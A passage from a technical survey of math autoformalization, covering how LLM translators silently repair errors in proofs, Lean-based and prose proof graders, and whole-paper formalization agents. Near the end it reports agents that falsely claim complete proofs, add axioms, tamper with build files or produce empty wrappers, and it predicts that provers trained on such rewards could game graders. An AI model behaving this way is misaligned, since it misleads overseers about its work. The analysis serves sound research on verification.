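example (change paid cost : ℝ) (h : change = paid + cost) :
    change = paid + cost := by sorry

-- "The segment is 12 units long" (it is 13)
example : (12 : ℝ) = 12 := by sorry
```

Lean can prove all four translations. Kimina-Autoformalizer's version assumes 3ˣ = 5, which no natural number x satisfies, so any conclusion follows. Qwen Plus's version of the fraction uses natural-number division, which rounds down, so both sides are 0. Claude Opus 4.7 listed the false equation about the change as a hypothesis. GPT-5.2 dropped the geometry and kept only the number.

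The last example shows why Cornish and colleagues test steps in pairs. If GPT-5.2 treated the correct step the same way, it would write 13 = 13, which Lean can also prove, and the translation would look successful. Only the corrupted version of the step shows that the translation has no connection with the segment.

The tests that catch bad theorem statements also catch some of these cases. A prover can derive a contradiction from 3ˣ = 5 over the natural numbers, and a short program can detect a conclusion that is also a hypothesis. The fraction example has no contradictory hypotheses and no repeated claim, so a reader has to know how Lean divides natural numbers to spot the problem. StepFun-Formalizer's correction of 2 × 54 = 118 is even harder to detect from the Lean code alone. It replaced 118 with 108, which makes the equation true, so the change is visible only in comparison with the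 original sentence.

### Errors inside a complete proof

When a wrong step is part of a full proof, the translator has more clues to the correct version, from the theorem and the surrounding text. Gui and colleagues tested this alongside their rewording experiments. They took problems with written solutions from miniF2F and MATH-500, a set of 500 school competition problems, and made 2,637 small edits, each in one place. An edit changed a number, replaced a symbol such as + or ≤ with its opposite, or deleted the justification of a step but kept its result. Seven models then translated each edited theorem and proof together, with one attempt per model.

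If a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, for example, an edit can change the second equation to 2x = 16. The translation counts as faithful if it contains `2 * x = 16`, reverted if it contains `2 * x = 14`, and unclear if it contains neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the labels. One of the researchers checked 150 of them by hand and doubted two of them.

The table shows the percentage of outputs that were faithful, counting only those that were either faithful or reverted. Each figure is a plain average of the paper's rates over both datasets and, in the first two columns, over number and symbol edits.

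| Model | Edit in the theorem | Edit in the proof | Deleted justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover 1.7B | 80 | 6 | 51 |
| Kimina-Prover 8B | 69 | 5 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 64 | 8 | 30 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 59 | 7 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 | 6 | 29 |
| ProofBridge | 72 | 42 | 21 |
| ProofFlow | 56 | 26 | 31 |

The five models not built for proof translation kept about 6 per cent of the edits made inside proofs. ProofBridge and ProofFlow kept more, but still restored the original more than half the time. One edited proof contained the step "Rewrite 4 as 5²", and ProofBridge wrote a proof that 4 = 2².

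These percentages leave out the unclear outputs, which are common. Many of them close the whole proof with an automatic tactic such as `norm_num`, so the edited number never appears. This is as bad for a grader as a reverted number, because the error can't make Lean reject the file. Of all 1,274 number and symbol edits inside proofs, ProofBridge and ProofFlow each kept 254, or 20 per cent, so the gap between them disappears. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 17.

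In the paper's tests, the errors had little effect on whether the outputs compiled. The next table gives the percentage that compiled for the original proofs and for the proofs with one number changed.

| Model | miniF2F, original | miniF2F, changed | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover 1.7B | 38.5 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 35.6 |
| Kimina-Prover 8B | 44.7 | 41.9 | 49.2 | 45.0 |
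| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | 5.7 | 18.3 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 9.8 | 13.3 | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.3 | 48.5 | 58.0 | 57.9 |
| ProofBridge | 37.3 | 36.1 | 33.2 | 33.9 |
| ProofFlow | 26.6 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 19.6 |

The comparison is imperfect because a few changed numbers leave the proof valid, a few problems had no number to change, and single attempts are noisy. But with Gemini and ProofBridge, the original and altered proofs pass at practically equal rates, and by Bayes' rule, a pass is no evidence of correctness if wrong proofs pass as often as right ones. ProofFlow, which states each step as its own lemma, is the only system whose pass rate fell clearly on both datasets, but about two thirds of its passes remained.

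Deleted justifications are a less clear-cut test of faithfulness. Models supplied the missing reasoning in 57 to 86 per cent of the identifiable cases on miniF2F. Kimina-Prover 1.7B appears to be the most faithful, but about two thirds of its faithful outputs had an empty proof. Without them, its faithfulness rate on miniF2F falls from 42.6 to 12.9 per cent. Gui and colleagues count even a one-line tactic as a reversion, because a faithful translation should leave the gap visible. This rule is strict, since every system that hands lemmas to a prover fills gaps by design.

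Translation can lose the argument of a correct proof too. On the original miniF2F proofs, 46.3 per cent of Gemini's outputs compiled, but only 17.2 per cent compiled and also matched both the written theorem and the written argument. Retrying until a translation compiles makes the check much easier to pass. Taking the first of eight attempts that compiled raised ProofBridge's compilation rate on miniF2F from 37.9 to 87.3 per cent, averaged over the five wordings. But two wordings of the same problem also gave different results more often, 24.7 per cent of the time, up from 20.2 per cent with one attempt. On MATH-500 the disagreement rose from 14.9 to 21.0 per cent.

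### Student mistakes in LeanSide

Planted errors may be easier or harder to preserve in translation than the ones people make. LeanSide, the Berkeley tutoring system, provides a small sample of real student mistakes. Experts compared each step with its Lean translation and judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2 per cent) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19 per cent). The translator was therefore about ten times as likely to change the meaning of an incorrect step as of a correct one.

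The most common cause, in 12 cases, was a loop that sends Lean's error messages back to the model. If a student left out a transpose and so multiplied two matrices whose dimensions don't fit, Lean rejected the product as a type error, and the loop continued until the model put the transpose back. The prompt told the model to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong, but the model couldn't do that and also produce a statement that compiled. For mistakes of this kind, Lean's error correctly shows that the student's step is wrong, and a repair loop discards it. A system could keep the first error message and check whether the mismatch is already in the student's proof.

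Guo and colleagues report that LeanSide almost never accepts a wrong step, but they measured this only on the steps it translated faithfully, where it accepted one. They don't report how many of the 22 unfaithfully translated steps it also accepted, so the number of accepted mistakes is between 1 and 23 out of 117.

When asked, students recognized 83 per cent of the unfaithful steps from LeanSide's plain-language version of each step. In 11 rounds of revision, a student found a mistake by noticing that the verified claim differed from what they had written. In three cases nobody noticed, usually because the step was marked green and the student was looking at the steps with error messages.

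Students found two further cases only by opening the Lean code, a check that automatic grading lacks. One student found that a verified step was true only because both sides had reduced to 0 = 0. Another found that the prover had used the final conclusion to prove a step leading up to it.

### Why translators repair errors

Training is the most obvious cause. The usual training data pair a correct written proof with Lean that compiles, so a model never sees a faithful translation fail. Jana and colleagues fine-tuned ProofBridge on such pairs. Kimina-Prover and other provers also use reinforcement learning that rewards proofs Lean accepts, which favors repairing a bad step over copying it. Cornish and colleagues regard silent correction as a likely side effect of training models to write correct Lean. Neither they nor Gui and colleagues retrained a model to test this, so it remains a plausible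 guess.

Context also matters, because an edit in the middle of a proof conflicts with the theorem and every sentence around it, and the original number is the easiest one to predict. An edit to the theorem itself conflicts with less text, which fits the much higher figures in the first column of the table of edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and restored the original in most theorems too, probably because it remembered or re-derived the problems, which are public. If so, it might alter new theorems less often.

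The prompt also matters. When Gui and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for Lean that compiles, it reverted more than 90 per cent of the identifiable edits inside proofs. When Cornish and colleagues asked it to copy errors exactly, it produced the most refutable translations of corrupted steps among the general models. The results aren't cleanly comparable, because Cornish and colleagues wanted only a statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. It still seems unwise to ask a single model for both a faithful translation and a compiling file in the same prompt.

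*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) has the opposite priority. Its instructions to the translator forbid weakening a hypothesis, choosing definitions that make the goal vacuous, or replacing a claim with a weaker corollary, and say that a "faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." LeanSide's 12 repaired mistakes show that an instruction alone isn't enough when a loop in the same system requires code that compiles. Cornish and colleagues suggest adding wrong steps to the training data so that a model learns to keep errors in its translation. Some graders use pipelines built to prevent silent correction.

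Neither study covers the newest models. The strongest they tested were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate textbook statements far better than GPT-5.2 did. Better models may follow an instruction to preserve errors more reliably, but they are also better at proving theorems, which makes a repair easier to find. In the example from Bastounis and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra Ultra repaired the proof when asked for a file that compiles. Anyone running such a grader can measure how often wrong proofs pass by planting errors in proofs known to be correct and counting how many are still accepted.

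### When a true theorem is enough

If Lean accepts a repaired proof, the theorem is still true, and the repair has only improved the argument. For some purposes, that is enough. A mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture holds can take the Lean proof and ignore the prose, as can someone adding a result to Mathlib or using a theorem as a step in a larger formal proof.

The reply assumes that the translator did not change the theorem. When Gui and colleagues edited theorems, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only about a fifth of the identifiable edits in its translations. If a model's wrong answer is part of the statement, a translator that corrects it will produce a valid proof of something the model never claimed. A person or a simple program should therefore write the model's answer into the Lean statement, and the translator should not be able to change it.

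When the theorem is unchanged, a repaired proof also shows that the written argument could be repaired, but a pass doesn't record how much had to change. In the polynomial example, the repair moves a square from one factor to the other, and a teacher might take off a mark or two for the error. `claim_repaired` keeps nothing of the faulty step but gets the same pass.

If the translation repairs an error in a proof, a pass from Lean doesn't help with marking a student's work, finding the first wrong step, or teaching a model to reason correctly, because all three depend on the steps as written. *FaithSieve* points out that proving a implies c doesn't establish the written steps from a to b and from b to c.

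Readers of a research paper often need the steps too, because they reuse lemmas and methods as well as the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code published alongside it. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a differential equation's solution by the first m + 4 derivatives of the input F. The corresponding Lean theorems need m + 5, because the Lean proof sums a different series. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper's lemma is false, and the weaker bound can still serve in the Lean proof of the main theorem. But a mathematician who wants the sharper estimate for another problem must rely on the written argument, which Lean hasn't checked.

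## Grading, answer selection and training rewards: Lean checks compared with model judges

A formal check can be useful even when it doesn't show whether the written argument is correct. If a model has answered the same question many times, a program only has to pick the right answer, and the earliest systems that translated model-written solutions used formal checks this way. Grading a single proof is harder, and using the grade as a training reward is harder still, because the model adapts to the check's mistakes.

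### Choosing among sampled answers

The usual way to choose among many sampled answers is majority voting, which takes the most common one. In *Don't Trust*, Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024) applied it only to solutions that had passed a formal check in Isabelle.

The system takes the final answer from a written solution and adds it to the problem as a claim. In one problem, 30 per cent of a Math Club are in the Science Club, 80 per cent of the Science Club are in the Math Club, and the Science Club has 15 members. The question is how many students are in the Math Club. If the answer given is 40, the claim is true, because 30 per cent of 40 and 80 per cent of 15 are both 12. If it is 50, the claim is false, so no prover can prove it if the translation is faithful.

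A model translates each claim ten times and writes a sketch of the solution for each translation. Automatic provers try to fill the gaps in each sketch, and the solution stays in the vote if any of the ten attempts succeeds. If no solution passes, the system uses ordinary majority voting. A translation is discarded if Isabelle can derive a contradiction from its hypotheses or if the model judges it unfaithful.

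Zhou and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem from the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. For the results in the last column, GPT-3.5 translated the statements, and Minerva still wrote the sketches.

| Problems | One sample | Majority vote | Vote among verified, Minerva only | Vote among verified, GPT-3.5 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
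| GSM8K | 48.6 | 67.2 | 71.4 | 79.4 |
| Number theory | 12.2 | 23.7 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| Algebra | 33.3 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 63.2 |
| Prealgebra | 34.1 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| MultiArith | 85.7 | 96.6 | 98.8 | 99.0 |

Much of this gain came from checking the answer rather than the reasoning. In number theory, the system solved 29.2 per cent of problems when the provers received only the statement, without a sketch, so about two thirds of the improvement over majority voting did not depend on the written solution. In algebra, the version without sketches did no better than majority voting.

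Answer selection can also work with a check that misses most correct solutions. Suppose that 20 of the 64 samples give the right answer and 30 agree on the same wrong one, so majority voting picks the wrong answer. If 30 per cent of the right samples and 5 per cent of the wrong ones pass the check, about 6 right samples remain against 1 or 2 wrong ones, and the vote picks the right answer. Only the ratio of the two pass rates matters, and here it has to exceed 1.5. These pass rates no longer hold if the translator makes the same mistake every time. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a problem that requires x to be positive. If the translation omits that condition, the wrong answer x = ±2 becomes correct, and every sample that gives it can pass.

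Yao, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *FANS*, moved the idea to Lean and dropped the written solution. Their translator, trained on 162,181 pairs of prose and Lean statements, translates only the question and the proposed answer. A prover then tries to prove the Lean statement, and the system combines the result with majority voting or with a reward model, which is a model trained to score solutions. The abstract reports relative gains of up to 1.91 per cent on MATH-500 and 8.33 per cent on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems. These correspond to rises from 62.6 to 63.8 per cent on MATH-500 (six problems) and from 30.0 to 32.5 per cent on AMC-23 (one problem). The strongest base model gained five problems on MATH-500 and none on AMC-23. Gains this small could easily be due to chance.

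### Scoring every step

Answer selection cannot separate two solutions that reach the same answer by different reasoning. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, therefore checked each reasoning step with Lean. GPT-4o writes a Lean statement for the step. If the step transforms an inequality, for instance, the old inequality becomes the hypothesis and the new one the conclusion. An existing prover then attempts the statement, and the step ends in one of four states:

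- it needs no check, because it only repeats or summarizes;
- the translation failed;
- the translation succeeded and the prover found a proof;
- the translation succeeded and the prover found no proof.

A small neural network takes the sequence of states as its only input and outputs a score between 0 and 1, so a solution with eight steps is represented by just eight symbols. Liu and colleagues chose a learned score because a proof attempt can fail for reasons other than a wrong step. The prover never tries to prove a step's negation, so none of the states records a refutation.

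They then combine this Lean score, which measures whether the steps followed, with one from a process reward model, which estimates from the prose after each step how likely the solution is to end in the right answer. Liu and colleagues tested the combination by choosing the best of five sampled solutions on GSM8K, MATH-500 and a set of college problems, and they report that it beat existing methods.

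All three systems were built for problems with a final answer, which proof problems lack. The states in *Safe* come closest to a grade for reasoning, but *Safe* used them to rank solutions and judged the ranking by the answers it picked.

### How FaithSieve builds a grade

*FaithSieve* directly grades a numbered proof of a given problem, returning either "correct" or the number of the first wrong step. It guards against two problems that also arise in translation. The prover may establish a different inference from the written one (a locality mismatch), or the Lean statement may differ in meaning from the prose (a semantic mismatch).

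The system rewrites the proof as a tree of proof states to address locality mismatches. As in Lean, each state consists of the facts available at that point and the goal still to be proved, but it is written in ordinary mathematical language. Each edge is one step in the argument, such as deriving a fact, splitting into cases or replacing the goal with a simpler one. The instructions forbid the model from correcting errors while it splits the proof into steps.

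Olympiad proofs produced about 16 edges on average, too many to check with Lean, so a model first gives every edge a suspicion score. The system selects the earliest edge that scores above 0.6 and up to six edges before it. It turns each selected edge into one or more explicit claims, whose form depends on the edge's type. For a case split, the claim is that the cases cover every possibility. If an edge both introduces a fact and changes the goal, the system checks the fact separately, so that the edge can't use the fact without proving it.

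The second safeguard is a faithfulness score for each Lean statement:

S = √(P · C) · H.

P is the average match between the premises of the prose claim and those of the Lean statement, C is the same for the conclusion, and H is an overall rating. A model assigns the ratings, with 1 for an exact match and 0 for something missing or contradicted. H is the average of five ratings that cover, among other things, the direction of implications and whether the statement is vacuous. If the conclusion matches perfectly, half the premises are missing and H is 0.8, then the score S is √0.5 · 0.8, or about 0.57. A statement that scores below the threshold goes back for revision, and a high score can't make up for a reversed implication or a changed conclusion.

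The search for a proof in Lean starts only after this. The prover tries to prove the claim if the suspicion score is low, and tries to prove its negation or find a counterexample if the score is high. After ten minutes without success, the result is inconclusive. Pure arithmetic goes to a program that uses much less compute. A step counts as wrong if its claim is refuted and the Lean statement is faithful, and the verdict is the earliest such step. If no step counts as wrong, a model reads all the evidence and decides. The final grade is therefore often still a model's judgment, based partly on evidence from Lean.

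One of the paper's examples has a step that concludes a = 4/3 from two equations. Lean proves that this is impossible:

```lean
example (a b : ℝ) (h₁ : 12 * a - 2 * b = 20) (h₂ : 9 * a + b = 14) :
    ¬ a = 4 / 3 := by
  intro h
  linarith
```

This shortened version leaves out the rest of the problem's context. The paper's commentary mistakenly says that the equations combine to 30a = 24, so that a = 4/5. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. This doesn't affect the Lean result, which is only that a is not 4/3.

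### What FaithSieve gained over a direct judge

The tests used 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory and 200 university-level problems. GPT-4o wrote the proofs, so the errors are ones that a model makes on its own. Doctoral students in mathematics marked the first wrong step. For comparison, the same base model acted as a direct judge, reading the problem and the numbered proof once. "Verdict" is the percentage of proofs correctly classified as right or wrong, and "exact" also requires the right step number for wrong proofs.

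| Test set and base model | Verdict, direct judge | Verdict, FaithSieve | Exact, direct judge | Exact, FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, GPT-5.4 | 88.3 | 93.7 | 72.3 | 81.4 |
| Olympiad, Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 74.0 |
| University, GPT-5.4 | 87.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| University, Qwen3.5-9B | 76.5 | 78.5 | 61.0 | 69.5 |

With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve improved on the direct judge only by flagging fewer correct proofs. On the olympiad set, the direct judge wrongly flagged 33 of the 153 correct proofs and FaithSieve flagged 14, while each accepted 8 of the 197 wrong proofs. On the university set, FaithSieve wrongly flagged 9 of the 130 correct proofs, compared with 22 for the direct judge, but accepted 6 of the 70 wrong proofs, compared with 4. The formal evidence cleared correct steps that a model had marked as doubtful. It didn't help catch more wrong proofs, partly because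 the direct judge had missed so few, and perhaps also because steps not marked as doubtful may never be checked in Lean.

The team also removed parts of the system and measured exact accuracy on the olympiad set again.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 81.4 | 74.0 |
| Small steps reviewed by a model, no formal checks | 73.4 | 71.1 |
| Faithfulness gate loosened | 70.9 | 70.9 |
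| Formal checks on the original, larger steps | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Direct judge | 72.3 | 53.7 |

Splitting the proof into small steps produced most of the small model's improvement, and Lean added about three points. For GPT-5.4, splitting alone did little, and the formal checks added eight points. When the system accepted formal checks too readily, GPT-5.4 did worse than with no Lean evidence.

The gate is weaker than this suggests. Two experts compared 135 Lean statements with the claims they came from. The gate had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful statements, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. Its precision was 89 per cent, mainly because 85 per cent of the statements were faithful to begin with. Six of the 13 unfaithful statements it accepted were vacuous or trivial, and a program can catch many of those without a model judge. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes vacuity checks and numerical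 checks, which compare the values in a statement with those in the source. Together, they caught errors that every model judge in its tests had missed. These checks work only for theorems with values to compute or with complete proofs.

On a sample of 50 problems with GPT-5.4, FaithSieve also used about 125,000 tokens per proof, compared with about 900 for a direct judge. A fair comparison should therefore let the direct judge use a similar number of tokens. *FaithSieve* includes such a test, though only with Qwen3.5-9B, on 200 short reasoning problems about arithmetic, shuffled objects and nested brackets. The complete system reached 61.0 per cent exact accuracy. A vote among 241 direct judgments, which used the same number of tokens, reached 51.0 per cent, no better than a single judgment, because the model tended to repeat the same mistake. An agent that split the solution into steps and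 debated suspected errors in prose reached 55.5 per cent with 83 per cent of the tokens. On the university proofs, GPT-5.4 with two critics and an adjudicator reached 76.0 per cent, against 84.5 for FaithSieve, but that test did not equalize token use.

The results don't extend to all of mathematics. The olympiad set leaves out geometry and combinatorics, which are hard to state in Lean. Among the university subjects, FaithSieve got all 40 linear algebra proofs exactly right but only 60 per cent of the convex analysis proofs, and in convex optimization it tied with the direct judge. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and stronger models may make subtler errors.

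### Judges that keep the proof in prose

If small steps account for much of the gain, a grader might keep them and drop Lean, as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* does. A model rewrites the proof as modules, each stating its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. A dependency graph like ProofFlow's links the modules, and a second structure records which assumptions each module inherits, so that "let S be a vector space" at the start of a section applies throughout it. A model then checks each module separately, assuming its dependencies are correct. Another model turns the reported errors into a verdict. The whole procedure runs several times, and a proof must pass every run to be accepted.

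In one solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, an early proposition shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses it as if all nonzero elements of S had the same sign, which doesn't follow. The rewritten proof puts both statements in one short module, which makes the gap easy to see. Because the modules are in prose, a proof can also cite published results that Mathlib lacks. But a model, rather than Lean's kernel, decides whether each module is right.

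The team tested the method against a direct judge on three benchmarks:

- Hard2Verify has 200 model-written solutions to olympiad and Putnam problems, with an expert label for every step. With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both methods found around 90 per cent of the wrong steps, but the modules produced 28 per cent fewer false alarms per proof.
- A set of 100 research papers has 109 errors that the authors later corrected. Both methods missed roughly 40 per cent of the errors, though the modules found more and raised fewer false alarms. Some of these "false" alarms may be real errors that nobody has reported.
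- The smallest set has 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. With GPT-5.5 and a single run, the modules recovered 66 per cent of the errors that referees had found, compared with 54 per cent for the direct judge, at nearly the same precision. With 24 errors in total, the difference is about three errors.

The improvement is less clear for verdicts on whole proofs. On Hard2Verify, the modules caught more flawed proofs, but their precision was not higher at every setting.

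Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, start from the cost of mistakes. When a model produces many attempts at an open problem, few are right, and rejecting a right one may lose a discovery. They therefore fix the share of correct solutions that a judge may wrongly reject, say at 5 per cent, and then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. If p is the share of solutions that are correct, f the share of correct ones rejected and r the share of wrong ones rejected, an expert has to read

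1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

solutions for each correct one found. With p and f both at 5 per cent, raising r from 38.4 to 70.4 per cent reduces this number from about 13 to 7.

Nie and colleagues measured those values of r on a set of Putnam problems, for a vote among 16 direct judgments and for their own method, OSVerify. OSVerify splits the work into proposing errors and confirming them, on the idea that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one. One model reads the solution as a whole and then in successively smaller parts, and lists anything that might be wrong. Another model, with the complete solution in view, judges each suspected error 16 times as unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any suspected error receives, and OSVerify rejects the solution if that score is above the threshold.

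The table gives the percentage of wrong solutions rejected when at most 5 per cent of correct ones are also rejected. The base model is gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model chosen to simulate the case where problems are too hard for a judge.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 16 direct judgments | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
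| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

Nie and colleagues set each threshold using the correct solutions in the same test set. The 5 per cent limit therefore holds for these solutions, and a user would have to set the threshold on separate proofs before relying on it. They also applied the method with stronger models to 11 OpenAI preprints and found errors in every one. Experts confirmed the errors, and the main results still held after correction.

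Hard2Verify is the only benchmark that allows a comparison of the two prose methods on the same proofs with the same base model, because Nie and colleagues also ran the module method on it. The table again gives the percentage of wrong solutions rejected.

| Method on Hard2Verify | No correct solution lost | At most 5% lost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among direct judgments | 60.9 | 69.2 |
| OSVerify | 83.2 | 84.7 |
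| Modules, with voting | 0 | 89.6 |
| Modules to propose errors, OSVerify to confirm them | 92.6 | 94.4 |

The modules with voting rejected more wrong solutions than OSVerify when up to 5 per cent of correct ones could be rejected too. When no correct solution could be rejected, voting could not reject any wrong ones, because at least one correct solution scored as badly as the worst of them. Confirming each proposed error removed that problem, and the combination did best in both columns.

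Neither prose method has been run on FaithSieve's test sets, and FaithSieve has not been run on Hard2Verify. FaithSieve's 81.4 per cent and the 94.4 per cent above measure different things on different proofs, so they don't show whether Lean adds anything to a well-organized prose judge. The best evidence that it does is that GPT-5.4 scored eight points lower on the olympiad proofs without formal checks. However, there is reason for doubt, because the prose version in that comparison was a stripped-down FaithSieve without the separate error-confirmation stage that improved OSVerify's results.

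### The Lean verdict as a training reward

Models that write Lean, such as Kimina-Prover, are routinely trained by reinforcement learning on whether Lean accepts their proofs. The kernel checks exactly what the model wrote. For an informal proof, the reward would instead depend on whether its translation passes, and none of the works discussed so far reports a training run that used such a reward. The following is therefore a prediction about such a run, based on the error rates of the check.

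Let q be the probability that the model's proof is correct, s the share of correct proofs that pass and w the share of wrong proofs that pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else, the expected reward is

qs + (1 − q)w.

The average reward rises by s − w for each unit increase in q, where q is the share of proofs that are correct, and s and w are the pass rates for correct and wrong proofs. A good reward therefore needs a large gap between the two pass rates. With the illustrative values of 60 and 5 per cent from the discussion of failed checks, the gap is 55 points. If geometry proofs pass 10 per cent of the time when correct and 2 per cent when wrong, the gap is 8 points, and the same improvement in accuracy raises the reward by about a seventh as much. If nothing in a topic passes, every attempt gets a reward of zero and the model learns nothing. This is a realistic worry,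 since Zhou and colleagues left geometry and probability out of their tests, and Liu and colleagues note that Lean may struggle to express geometry and combinatorics.

The reward can also favour a worse way of writing. Suppose a model can solve a geometry problem with a classical argument that is right 90 per cent of the time, or with coordinates, where it is right 60 per cent of the time. Correct classical arguments pass the check 50 per cent of the time, correct coordinate proofs pass 90 per cent of the time, and wrong proofs of either kind pass 5 per cent of the time. The expected rewards are

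- classical: 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.455;
- coordinates: 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 0.56.

Training would push the model towards coordinates, although its coordinate proofs are wrong four times as often. It would also push the model towards fewer, larger steps, which are harder for a person to follow. In the earlier calculation, where each correct step passes 95 per cent of the time, a correct eight-step proof passes only 66 per cent of the time, but the same argument in two steps would pass 90 per cent.

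Silent correction raises the other pass rate, w. In tests by Gui and colleagues with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the translator, proofs with one altered number passed about as often as the originals. The gap between s and w then almost disappears, so a model would get practically no extra reward for avoiding such errors. It could learn which errors the translator repairs. The faulty proof that x² + 1 > x would get full reward whenever the translator repairs it, and so would a proof consisting only of "obviously" if the prover can prove the theorem alone. Presenting a doubtful claim as well known could also be rewarded, since the translator may turn it into a hypothesis.

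A reward with three outcomes helps with some of this. If training skips the inconclusive proofs, the counts from the earlier example give an average reward of 60/61 for correct proofs (60 passed, 1 refuted) and 5/35 for wrong ones (5 passed, 30 refuted), a gap of 84 points instead of 55. But the other 65 wrong proofs are no longer penalized, so a model that can't solve a problem is best off writing something that Lean can neither prove nor refute, such as vague steps or true claims without reasons.

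Sending those proofs to a model judge closes that gap, but the model being trained may learn to satisfy the judge rather than write correct proofs. At FaithSieve's 125,000 tokens per proof, grading a million proofs would take 125 billion tokens. Using a model judge for most proofs and the Lean check for a random sample would take fewer. In either case, s and w have to be measured repeatedly during training, because the model's writing changes and error rates from the start of the run stop applying.

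The closest thing to such a run in these works trains the judge instead of the prover. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning, without Lean, to teach OSVerify's validator to tell serious errors from minor or imaginary ones. Any error proposed in a correct solution counts as a false alarm. In a wrong solution, an untrained validator with a reference answer judges each proposed error five times, and the error counts as serious if it is judged serious at least three times. Training helped most on the Putnam problems, but the training data included other Putnam problems. The improvement was about four points on the First Proof problems, which were new to the validator, and there was none on Hard2Verify.

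## Agents that formalize whole papers, and the claims made for Gauss

The graders above handle proofs of about a page. Formalizing a research paper can require hundreds of lemmas, as well as definitions that Mathlib lacks, and a model can't write all of that in one attempt. Autoformalization agents work on such papers for hours or days, using Lean, a search tool and often several copies of a model at once. The best known is Gauss, which Math, Inc. built and used in early 2026 to complete Lean proofs of two famous results about packing spheres. Math, Inc. has not published how Gauss works, so two open systems from mid-2026, LeanMarathon and Trellis, are a better guide to how such agents run.

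### A shared plan and restricted agents

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, keep the whole state of a project in one Lean file, which they call the blueprint. Each entry for a lemma or theorem pairs a Lean statement with a prose statement and a prose proof. An entry for the faulty step in the running example would look like this:

```lean
@[blueprint "lem:step-one"
  (statement := /-- For every real $x$, $x^2 \ge x$. -/)
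  (proof := /-- Immediate. -/)
  (title := "Lower bound for the square")
  (latexEnv := "lemma")]
lemma step_one (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 ≥ x := by
  sorry
```

A run starts from the paper and a separate list of the theorems to prove, and it proceeds as follows.

1. The Blueprinter, an agent that reads the paper, writes the whole blueprint with a placeholder for every proof.
2. The Target-Reviewer, which can't edit anything, compares each main theorem in Lean with the theorem on the list. Proving starts only when it finds no mismatch.
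3. Workers run in parallel. Each takes one entry whose prerequisites already have proofs, checks the Lean statement against the prose, and looks for a counterexample. Only then does it try to prove the lemma, using Lean's error messages. It can add helper lemmas, but it can't change the statement.
4. A fixed program tests every proposed change before it enters the shared file. The file has to compile, the prose proof has to cite the same lemmas that the Lean proof uses, and every lemma has to feed into a later result.
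5. The Refiner, which also reads the paper, repairs the problems that Workers report. If a corrected statement breaks a finished proof, the proof becomes a placeholder again.

The rounds continue until no placeholder remains. The restrictions came from a failed attempt. In an earlier version, the Refiner couldn't see the paper, and a Worker could give up on any proof it expected to exceed a set number of lines. After about twelve days, one project still had 26 `sorry`s and had proved none of its target theorems. The Refiner had invented mathematics that the paper doesn't contain, and Workers had cited length as a reason to stop. With both rules changed, the same paper took about three days. Zhang, Sun and colleagues conclude that both changes were necessary, but the two changes were made together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

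### How a run can claim more than it has proved

Pegden (2026), in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy*, designed Trellis at Carnegie Mellon University after watching simpler agents overstate their results. The simplest design is a script that tells an agent to continue until it reports that it has finished. Pegden describes what can go wrong with it:

- The agent reports a complete proof although the project still contains `sorry`s. It might also add an axiom or tamper with the files that control the build.
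- The agent proves a different theorem. A single unfaithful definition, buried deep in the project, can change the meaning of every target.
- The agent keeps working without getting closer to a proof. In one experiment it spent about 150 cycles renaming and repackaging the same unproved hypothesis, in a file that grew to thousands of lines.

Pegden calls this last behaviour empty wrapping. A minimal version in Lean is:

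```lean
lemma reduction (h : ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 + 1 > x) (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 + 1 > x := h x
```

Lean accepts the lemma, and it contains no `sorry`. But the hypothesis `h` is the whole theorem, so `h` still has to be proved elsewhere. Counting lines or `sorry`s would not reveal this.

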